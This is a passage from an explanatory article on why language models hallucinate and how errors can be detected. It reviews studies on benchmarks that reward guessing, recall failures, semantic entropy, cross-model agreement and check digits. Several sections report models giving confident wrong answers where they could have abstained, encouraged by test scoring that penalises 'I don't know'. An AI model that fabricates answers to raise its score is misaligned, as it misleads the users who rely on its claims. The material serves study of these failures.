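Base models also make errors by repeating common misconceptions in their training text. Other errors, such as DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK, don't involve stored facts. V3 receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes individual letters hard to count. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, counts them reliably by spelling the word out.

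### Tests that reward guessing

A gap in a model's knowledge doesn't cause a hallucination if the model says it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers judge them by tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a birthday guessed at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point more than abstaining.

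If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns

p − (1 − p)L

on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table gives the average score for a guess, and abstaining always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
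| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

An image decoder faces the same choice between a guess and a question mark, and there too the scoring rule decides which is better.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6, but one that doesn't help the user gets only a 3 or 4. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with hallucinations.

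A later version of the paper appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The figures for the four larger models come from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
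| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Although o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When prompted to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

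That change is the best evidence for separating guessing from compression. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a difference in memory can't explain the extra errors. The instruction turned non-answers into answers on about 62% of the questions, but the share of right answers rose by only about 6 percentage points. Evidently, GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. A shortage of memory, or any of the other gaps, may explain why it lacked those answers, but the instruction determined whether it made up answers or declined.

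Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt can also reduce guessing. With one point deducted for each error, Grok 4 scored 0.02 per question when the prompt didn't mention the deduction and 0.22 when it did. GPT-5 improved from 0.05 to 0.18. But all four of the larger models were still too confident when the stated penalty was 3 or 9. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

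The argument about tests proves that right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best strategy, and developers clearly care about their scores. But Kalai and colleagues didn't train otherwise identical models under different grading rules, so their experiments can't show how much of today's guessing comes from the tests. The base model already tends to supply a date because the text it learned from usually does, so grading may preserve that habit more than it creates it.

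### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail on facts that their weights already hold. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name the band when asked who played its first gig there. A test that records only that the answer was wrong can't distinguish this failure from a fact the model never learned.

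The researchers, from Google and the Technion in Israel, call a fact *encoded* if a model can reproduce it in a setting like the one in which it probably learned it. A model *knows* a fact if it can also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. The procedure works like this:

1. A program picks a name, date or other detail in an article that would be hard to guess from the text before it.
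2. The tested model receives the article up to that point, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it.
3. In a second test, the same passage ends in a direct question about the detail.
4. If more than half of the model's gradable answers to either test are right, the fact counts as encoded. The model gets eight attempts at each.
5. The model then answers four questions without the passage. Two ask for the detail, and two give the detail and ask for the subject.
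6. If more than half of the answers to each of these four questions are right, the fact counts as known.

The other four questions are multiple-choice versions. The researchers tested 13 models with and without *thinking*, the intermediate text a model can produce before its final answer. They never allowed thinking in the encoding tests, so that a model couldn't work out a fact it hadn't stored. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded more than 4 million answers, and its grades matched GPT-5's in 98.2% of the cases used to compare them.

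GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25% to 33%. With thinking, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, leaving 11% to 12% of all facts unrecalled. Fewer than 5% of replies were non-answers or otherwise hard to grade, so most failures were wrong answers rather than admissions of ignorance.

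The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. The smaller model's limited capacity could explain this gap, though Google also trained the larger model on more text. Recall failures made up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

**Gemini 3 Pro's trouble with rare facts was mostly in recalling them rather than storing them.** Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. The model had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking helped more with rare facts, adding 20.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for popular ones.

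Reversed questions showed a similar pattern. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In the multiple-choice versions, however, reversed questions were no harder for most models and were often easier, so the models could recognize answers that they failed to produce.

The definitions account for some of the gap between encoding and knowing, but not all of it. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model that passed each of the four questions 92% of the time, independently, would fail to know 28% of the facts. Real successes tend to occur together, which shrinks this effect, and GPT-5 failed on about 17% of its encoded facts even when asked in the original direction.

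Compression could also produce something that looks like a recall failure. Suppose the weights hold enough information to narrow an answer down to four towns, and the passage rules out three of them. The model will complete the passage correctly but fail on the bare question, even though it never stored the whole fact. Multiple-choice options can help in the same way. A fact classed as "encoded" in WikiProfile may therefore be only partly stored in the weights.

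The results for thinking are harder to reconcile with partial storage. Thinking gives the model more computation but no new information about the outside world, so if a model reliably finds an arbitrary fact after thinking, the information must already have been in its weights or in the question. Luck is also a poor explanation, because models built for thinking became more consistent when they used it, and they recovered far fewer of the facts they hadn't encoded, only 5% to 20%. So for the facts that thinking recovers, the original error was a failure of recall.

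The main objection is that training data covers Wikipedia facts unusually well. Developers value Wikipedia as a source, and other websites copy or repeat much of it. Calderon and colleagues also dropped any fact whose questions failed a check against Google Search, which probably removed some obscure ones. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to less prominent material. An encoding rate of 95% on Wikipedia is weak evidence about facts such as a birthday in a local obituary, and missing data or limited memory could still cause most errors on those facts.

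### Names that seem familiar

To abstain at the right moment, a model has to detect that it lacks an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced part of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found internal signals that favour declining to answer and are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, triggers other signals that suppress the default ones. The invented name Michael Batkin didn't trigger this suppression, and the model declined to answer. When the researchers switched on the signals for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

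The mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. Strengthening the signal for unknown entities could make a model refuse questions about known people and places, while strengthening the signal for known entities made it invent details about unknown ones. The signals therefore influence whether a model answers, but the experiments didn't measure how many everyday hallucinations happen because these signals misfire.

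Misplaced recognition and compression differ most clearly in which names they predict will produce the most false answers. If missing information alone caused false answers, completely unknown names should produce the most. But half-familiar names should produce more if the cause is misplaced recognition, because an unknown name leaves the model's default refusal in place.

Models differ widely in how they handle unknown names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented names of microbes and allowed them to answer "NA" if they didn't know the species. The models answered "NA" 66% of the time and classified the non-existent species in nearly all other cases. The rate of false answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

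None of the models could have stored facts about these species, so the difference must come from how they responded to an unfamiliar name. GPT-5-nano also did slightly better than the full GPT-5, which responded correctly 97.5% of the time. But a high score may only reflect a tendency to reject anything obscure, as with the invented terms in *PhantomBench*.

### How often current models guess

The AA-Omniscience benchmark can be used to separate a model's factual knowledge from its behavior when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, built it from difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model does not answer correctly, including those it declines or answers only partly. The *net score* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage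 of wrong ones.

When the AA-Omniscience benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 at its highest setting. The gain reflects real progress because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

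Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score implies that it gets about 12% wrong, and the remaining 9% are partial answers or abstentions. When it fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about 57% of the time. Two configurations of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon at its medium setting and Argon at its high setting, have hallucination rates of only 4%.

LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, at 8%. With about 1.7 billion parameters, it can store very little by current standards, so a model doesn't need a large memory to have a low hallucination rate. The rate doesn't measure usefulness, though, since a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero.

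More knowledge can also come with more guessing. On the benchmark's older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, so wrong answers increased from about 22% to 24% of all questions. The two models received the same overall score because the increases in correct and wrong answers cancelled out.

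### Predictions that separate the explanations

All five explanations can account for errors on rare facts, so the finding that models do worse on these facts can't by itself show which explanation is right, though researchers often attribute it to limited memory. Comparing models of different sizes is a better test, but only if the models learn from the same text. Letting a model think before it answers most clearly distinguishes failed recall from missing data, because thinking can bring out a stored fact but can't supply an arbitrary one that the training data never contained.

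Giving a model permission to abstain adds no knowledge, so any fall in wrong answers shows that the model could already have declined some of those questions. More than one explanation can apply to the same error. A model may not know a person's birthday because the date was missing from its training data, yet recognize the person's name and guess because its training favoured giving an answer.

| Explanation | Rare facts | Larger models | More thinking | Permission to abstain |
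|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory | More errors, because training stores rare facts last | Fewer errors on facts in the training data | Little help, unless other stored facts imply the answer | Fewer wrong answers if the model can detect the gap |
| Missing data | More errors, especially on facts absent from the data | No help with arbitrary facts unless the data also grows | No help with arbitrary facts | Fewer wrong answers if the model can detect the gap |
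| Rewarded guessing | More guesses, because the model is less often sure | Fewer gaps, but the same tendency to guess at those that remain | No direct effect on the tendency to guess | A large fall in wrong answers, especially with a stated penalty |
| Failed recall | More errors, even on encoded facts | Little help once the model has encoded the fact | Many more right answers | Fewer wrong answers, but also abstentions on facts the model holds |
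| Failed recognition of ignorance | Most errors on half-familiar names | No clear prediction | Helps if the model uses it to check what it knows | Little help when a familiar name triggers a false signal |

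## What repeated answers and confidence scores can detect

When Kriesel scanned the same floor plan several times, one Xerox machine gave different wrong numbers on each run and another repeated the same ones. Comparing the scans could reveal the first machine's errors but not the second's. Similarly, detection methods that rely only on the language model itself work well on *varying errors*, which change from one attempt to the next, but badly on *repeating errors*, which recur every time.

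Asking a model again also tests less than scanning a page again, because the model answers from the same weights each time, while the scanner encodes the original page afresh. It is more like reopening a PDF, except that random sampling can change the output. Repetition can therefore show how widely a model spreads its probabilities, but it adds no information about the truth.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

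Two answers can differ in wording and still agree, like "Paris" and "It's Paris". The best-known way to allow for this is *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested at length in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, building on a 2023 paper by three of them. It works like this:

1. A program asks the model the same question ten times, with random sampling switched on.
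2. Another language model compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. A simpler version just counts the answers, and works about as well.
4. It computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is a group's share of the total.

Suppose we ask a model for Adam Kalai's birthday ten times and get 15 June six times, 3 July three times and 1 January once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Ten different dates would give 2.30 nats. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so 15 June is wrong, but if all ten answers were 15 June, the entropy would be zero, the same as for ten correct answers.

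Researchers usually score detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer. The models had between 7 and 70 billion weights. The questions came without their supporting passages, so most of the questions tested the models' memory.

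The method generates ten answers instead of one, then compares them in pairs, checking each pair in both directions. Nine comparisons are enough if all ten answers agree, but 45 are needed if they all differ. Long texts take more computation. To check short biographies by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split them into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to every question.

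Repeated answers can also differ without any of them being wrong. One model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The program put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Some questions also have several right answers. The number of jurors in a criminal trial depends on the country, so a model that gives different numbers may be right each time.

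Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They state that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, so its usefulness depends on how many errors the model repeats when asked the same question again.

### How many errors repeat

If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, ten samples will all contain that answer about 11% of the time. At 95% this rises to 60%, and at 99% to 90%. Taking more samples therefore helps much more with an error that appears 80% of the time than with one that appears 99% of the time.

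*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of hallucinations from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights were identical in all ten samples. The share with the same meaning in all ten was probably higher, since this figure counts only identical outputs. As a remedy, the paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain.

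Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, found far more repetition, but they used a looser definition. They asked four models with 7 or 8 billion weights each question three times, kept the questions that a model got wrong every time, and counted an error as repeating if at least two of the three answers agreed. One such answer was that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball. Repeating errors made up between 59% and 77% of the total for three of the models, and between 16% and 30% for the fourth, Dream. But two matching answers out of three are weak evidence of a fixed error, and many of these errors would probably have varied over ten attempts.

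Disagreement among the three answers detected varying errors well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For repeating errors, the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, which ranges from worse than chance to barely better. Much of that contrast is circular, because agreement also defined the two groups. When Darshan and colleagues measured the variation between whole responses in two other ways, the gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained for every model and question set.

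Commercial models can be harder to check this way. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with seven sets of 30 to 200 questions. The table gives the AUROC of three methods on GPT-5.4. All three use the same repeated answers, 20 per question for the cheque questions and ten for the rest.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Variation in token confidence |
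|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law, from memory | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions, from memory | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Invented financial texts | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Questions combining several facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Questions about a short passage | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Questions about regulatory filings | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

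Semantic entropy did little better than chance on most of these sets. For between 39% and 99% of the questions that models got wrong, depending on the set, all the answers fell into one group, so the entropy was zero.

That range probably overstates how often the errors repeated. The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough, rather than checking whether the answers implied each other. A similarity threshold can merge two amounts that differ by one digit, just as the scanners' threshold merged a 6 with an 8. The graded measure uses the same similarities without a threshold, and on the cheques it reached 0.77 where semantic entropy scored 0.50. It couldn't have done so if the answers had all been identical, so the grouping had discarded differences that help detect errors.

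Sampling more randomly doesn't reliably improve detection. On the questions that combine several facts, Pawar and colleagues found that a higher sampling temperature reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group from 89% to 79%. On the ambiguous questions, the AUROC of a detector that combined several signals fell from 0.70 at a moderate temperature to 0.46 at a high one.

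Some repeated errors are undetectable by any such measure. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that entropy compares an answer only with the model's other possible answers, not with the world, so five wrong answers with the same meaning look reliable. It proposes using the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, which may carry information that the probabilities lose. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) makes a more general argument by splitting the gap between a model's probabilities and the true ones into parts. One part depends on the true probability of every candidate word, so nobody can calculate it from the model's own numbers.

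### Confidence in a single answer

Using token probabilities takes much less computation than generating repeated answers, because the model calculates them anyway. But they also reflect the choice of words, so a low probability may only mean that there were other ways to word the same fact.

Averaging over a sentence can also hide low confidence in the one token that matters. Suppose 19 of a sentence's 20 tokens each have a probability of 99%, and the other, the last digit of a year, has 30%. The geometric mean is 93%, which looks confident. Pawar and colleagues describe an error of this kind, in which the model gave 15 December 2021 instead of 15 December 2022.

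Two recent methods try to preserve information that averaging loses. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) use the whole distribution of uncertainty across an answer's tokens, including its extremes. *HALT* (2026) tracks how the probabilities change from token to token, using up to about 20 candidates at each position. Many commercial services return these candidates, so the method needs no access to the model's internals. But GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, so the last column of the table shows how much the average confidence varied between the repeated answers, which is a cruder measure.

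Token confidence catches some repeated errors. When all the answers fell into one group, Pawar and colleagues found that an uncertainty score based on token confidence was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven sets. But between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers in these cases looked more certain than the median right answer. Guo and Li proved that, for an ideal learner with too little memory, no confidence threshold can separate the facts from the false statements that share their score.

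These scores don't carry over well to new settings. The best method varied with the model and the type of question, and even methods that need no training examples need a threshold suited to the task. A classifier that combined token confidence with disagreement was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons, but it had learned from labelled errors on the same kind of question, and the researchers didn't test it on other kinds.

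We can also ask the model whether its answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version in which the model is shown its main answer beside the alternatives it produced, then labels the main answer true or false. The score is the probability of "true". It averaged an AUROC of 0.70, below semantic entropy's 0.79, even with up to 20 solved examples in the prompt. It seemed to improve with model size, so it may do better on today's models. A phrase like "I'm certain" is a weaker sign, because stated and measured certainty can differ.

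A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether an answer is correct. It needs labelled examples and separate training for each model, because different models represent information differently. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison averaged 0.69, and it did worse when tested on a different set of questions from the one it was trained on. That is a serious drawback, since a detector is most useful on questions that nobody has labelled answers for yet.

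Several newer designs need less computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy without drawing extra samples, and others that predict from the question alone whether the answer will be correct. A system could use the second kind to decide whether to look something up before it writes anything. However, a probe trained to estimate semantic entropy will also tend to miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

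It is still unclear whether activations can reveal those errors. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that methods which read a model's activations in a fixed state also fail on them, and proposes using gradients to measure the model's sensitivity instead. Darshan and colleagues found more hopeful evidence in two *diffusion language models*, which fill in masked words over many steps. In one of them, LLaDA, average confidence on a set of trivia questions was 95% for both right and wrong answers. But a classifier trained on how confidence developed during the steps detected repeating errors in the two models with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79. So changes in confidence can help detect these errors, at least in small models of this type and on the kind of questions used for training.

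### Confident errors about facts the model can recall

It would be convenient if confident errors came only from false information in the training text. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, showed that models also make them about facts they can recall. They used models with between 7 and 27 billion weights and the following procedure:

1. They selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly over six attempts.
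2. They asked the questions again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are sitting a test, and the prompt advises guessing over leaving a blank.
3. They kept the wrong answers and measured the model's certainty by semantic entropy, by the probability of the answer's first token, and by that token's lead over the runner-up.
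4. They set the threshold for "certain" where it made the fewest mistakes in separating right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above that threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Post-training increased the certainty of wrong answers. About 20% of the wrong answers from the base version of Mistral had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9. Wrong answers from the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, had about the same certainty as those from the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more.

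Random noise doesn't explain these errors. With Mistral on trivia questions, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 28%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Simhi and colleagues also found that abstaining at low certainty left many of the errors in place, and that abstaining when sampled answers varied worked worst.

The range of 10% to 40% covers only errors on facts that the model had already recalled, after introductions that the researchers chose because they caused errors. It therefore doesn't measure the share of all hallucinations that are confident. Still, these errors are recall failures by definition, so a stable, confident error doesn't prove that the weights lack the fact.

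Rewording a question can also expose errors that repeating it can't, since the models had answered these same questions correctly without the introduction. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) classifies errors by whether an equivalent phrasing can correct them or they recur under every phrasing. (It calls the recurring kind "confabulation", nearly the reverse of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word.) An answer that survives rewording can still be wrong, because a common misconception will survive too.

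### Asking a different model

Asking a second model is closer to scanning the original page again, because its developers compressed the training text separately. If two models had each failed to retain a person's birthday and guessed independently, they would give the same wrong date only about once in 365 attempts. But models learn from much of the same text, so they may repeat the same mistakes and favor the same famous names.

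Different language models often make the same errors on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions in HELM, a collection of test results kept by Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

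Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, so a checker from another developer is the better choice, though it doesn't guarantee independent errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and design. This may be partly because the questions these models still get wrong have an especially tempting wrong option.

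Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

A larger panel doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but this is weak evidence that the panel had knowledge that was lost in the vote, since at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of questions with four options.

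These results probably overstate agreement on open questions, which have far more than three or nine possible wrong answers. Multiple-choice tests also supply the tempting wrong answer, so two models can both choose it even if neither would be likely to produce it unprompted. For random facts such as birthdays, disagreement between models should be more informative than these tests suggest, though none of these studies measured it.

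Darshan and colleagues provide a little evidence on open questions. They found 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong. LLaDA repeated its error on 248 of them, and Dream's answers varied on 181 of those 248 (73%). A user who asked Dream several times would therefore have had reason to doubt most of LLaDA's repeated errors. However, Dream's answers varied on about the same share of all 347 questions, so the result may reflect that Dream is more variable in general.

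Even when disagreement between two models is useful, it doesn't show which model is right, and a weaker second model will disagree with many correct answers.

### An information budget for answering

Chlon, Karim and Chlon (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, propose a rule for abstention that comes directly from the compression account. It applies to decisions based on supplied evidence, such as whether a set of passages supports a claim. The less likely the model considers a claim, the more information the rule demands before it lets an answer through:

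1. A program puts the passages in several different orders and records the probability q that the model gives to "supported" each time.
2. It takes the lowest of these values and calculates the required information. For a target reliability of 95%, that is 0.95 ln(0.95/q) + 0.05 ln(0.05/(1 − q)) nats.
3. It calculates the available information, which is the average KL divergence between a reference probability and the model's values of q.
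4. If the available amount is at least as large as the required amount, the system answers. Otherwise it abstains or looks for more evidence.

If the lowest q is 10%, the rule requires 1.99 nats, so a budget of 2.0 nats is just enough. If the lowest q is 2%, the rule requires 3.52 nats, and the same budget leads to abstention. Reordering the passages has the same purpose as rescanning, since their order shouldn't affect the verdict. In the paper's first experiment, the order did affect both models' probabilities, and the effect grew with the number of passages.

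The main test used 528 questions and one model, a version of Gemma 2 9B that the researchers had trained on similar data. The system abstained on 24% of the questions. Chlon and colleagues report a hallucination rate of at most 0.7% on the rest, but only 80.5% of those answers were correct. The figures can differ this much because the researchers counted hallucinations by a separate yes-or-no criterion. The accuracy figure is the better guide to how often an answer is false.

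A larger problem is that the reference probability in this test came from the correct answers. Suppose the model gives a claim a 10% chance of being supported in every order. If the correct answer is "supported", the available information is 2.30 nats, which exceeds the required 1.99, and the system answers. If the correct answer is "unsupported", only 0.11 nats are available, and the system abstains. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so whether the system responds depends on the correct answer.

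Another experiment raises doubts about what the budget measures. Chlon and colleagues gave a model four passages, zero to three of which supported the answer. As expected, more support reduced hallucinations, by 17.6 percentage points. But the first version of the paper reports that the measured budget rose by 0.375 nats with each supporting passage, while the revised version reports that it fell by the same amount. A falling budget is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets the model answer when the budget is large.

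No one seems to have tested the rule independently. The software company deepset has added it to an experimental part of its Haystack toolkit, and the documentation includes usage examples but no error rates.

According to the revised paper, the rule needs a way to check the answer, such as a database, a set of software tests or a second model of known reliability, and doesn't cover free text without one. To apply the rule to a birthday recalled from memory, the system would first have to look up the birthday.

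## Checks that the scanner failures suggest

People found the scanner errors by comparing the copies with something else, such as another number on the page, a page of known digits or an uncompressed scan. Each comparison has a counterpart for language models, and so do the warning in Xerox's settings and the later German ban. The pairings in the table are inferences from how the checks work. The studies that tested the language-model checks had other purposes, and their results don't depend on the comparison with scanners.

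| On the scanners | For a language model | How close the parallel is |
|---|---|---|
| A number that conflicts with the rest of the page | Checks on sums, dates, units and check digits | Close, but a model can make its own errors agree |
| A printed page of known digits | Questions with known answers | Close, but the test covers only the facts in it |
| A stored residual | A source document in the prompt | Loose, because the model can still misuse the source |
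| An uncompressed scan | A web search, or a search of the training text | Loose, because no single text is the original |
| A warning in the settings and a ban on the lossy mode | Labels on recalled claims and compulsory lookup | Close in principle, but apparently untested |

### Conflicts within an answer

The altered floor plan listed a smaller area for a large room than for the room next to it. A program can look for similar conflicts in a model's answer. A column of costs should add up to its total, a person's date of death should not come before their date of birth, and a dose in grams is suspicious if doctors prescribe the drug in milligrams. A failed check shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't always show which figure is wrong.

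These checks worked on the floor plan because an error in one number left the others intact. A language model, however, bases each word on the text before it. If it gets a year of birth wrong and then calculates the person's age from that year, the age and the year will agree. It can also add up a column of wrong figures correctly, so that the total matches them.

Asking a model about related details in separate conversations can expose some substitution errors. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal and Suzgun, 2023) tested this by having models produce references and then asking the same models who wrote them. Models including GPT-4 often gave inconsistent lists of authors for invented references, but often recalled who wrote real ones. Like repeated sampling, this check misses any error that the model repeats.

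Checks on single details are even weaker. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes invented references in which each part looks correct, so only a search for the whole reference reveals that it doesn't exist.

### A digit that checks the others

Some numbers contain their own consistency check. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, depends on the other twelve. To check an ISBN, a program multiplies every second digit by 3, adds up all 13 results and tests whether the total is a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615-7 the sum is

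9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 6 + 12 + 0 + 18 + 1 + 15 + 7 = 100,

so the number passes. If a scanner changed the first 6 to an 8, the total would be 102, and if it changed the second, which counts three times, the total would be 106. The check would catch either error. In fact it catches every change to a single digit, because no such change can move the total by a multiple of 10.

Several errors can cancel out, though. In an ISBN with three sixes, one of them in a tripled position, turning all three into eights would add 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 to the total, so the number would still pass. Swapping the neighbouring 6 and 1 in the example also goes unnoticed, because it lowers the total by 10.

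The ISBN check digit catches miscopied numbers much better than invented ones. A random 13-digit number passes one time in ten, because only one of the ten possible last digits fits. A number built to satisfy the rule always passes, so 978-0-306-40616-4 is valid whether or not any publisher has used it. Guo and Li built their false ISBNs this way.

Check digits can still catch many of the codes that language models invent. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 68 hospital discharge summaries. The models labeled medical terms with codes from SNOMED CT, an international system in which every code ends in a check digit. When the models wrote codes from memory, 19% to 55% of the distinct codes didn't exist in the current American edition. With repeats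 included, the share was 11% to 19%.

According to the paper's tables, 96% to 99% of the non-existent codes broke SNOMED's format rules, mostly because the check digit was wrong. (The paper's conclusion gives the share as about a third, which doesn't match the tables.) If the badly formed codes were rejected, at most about 2% of the remaining distinct codes would be non-existent.

That is better than the 90% we would expect for random numbers. One possible reason is that many invented codes are real codes with one wrong digit, the kind of error that check digits catch best. Another is that an invented code that passes the check may belong to a real concept, in which case it isn't counted as non-existent.

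The check can't detect a real code that is wrong for the term. In one version of the test, the researchers marked the terms, so the models only had to supply the codes. Of the real codes supplied, 52% of Opus 4.6's and 35% of GPT-5.2's were right. These figures may be too low, because the researchers work for a company that sells a rival system, and its software produced many of the reference labels. A slightly broader or narrower code could also count as wrong. But a valid code for the wrong condition would pass any check digit, and it is a plausible substitution like the scanner's false 8.

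### A test page for facts

Kriesel could measure the scanner's errors because he knew every digit on his test page. He also published an error-free copy that other scanner owners could print and scan on their own machines. A developer or customer can test a language model in a similar way by asking it a fixed set of questions with known answers, and can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

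The set of test questions has to be fairly large. If a model gets 1% of a certain kind of fact wrong, a test of 100 questions about such facts will find no errors 37% of the time. With 300 questions, that falls to about 5%.

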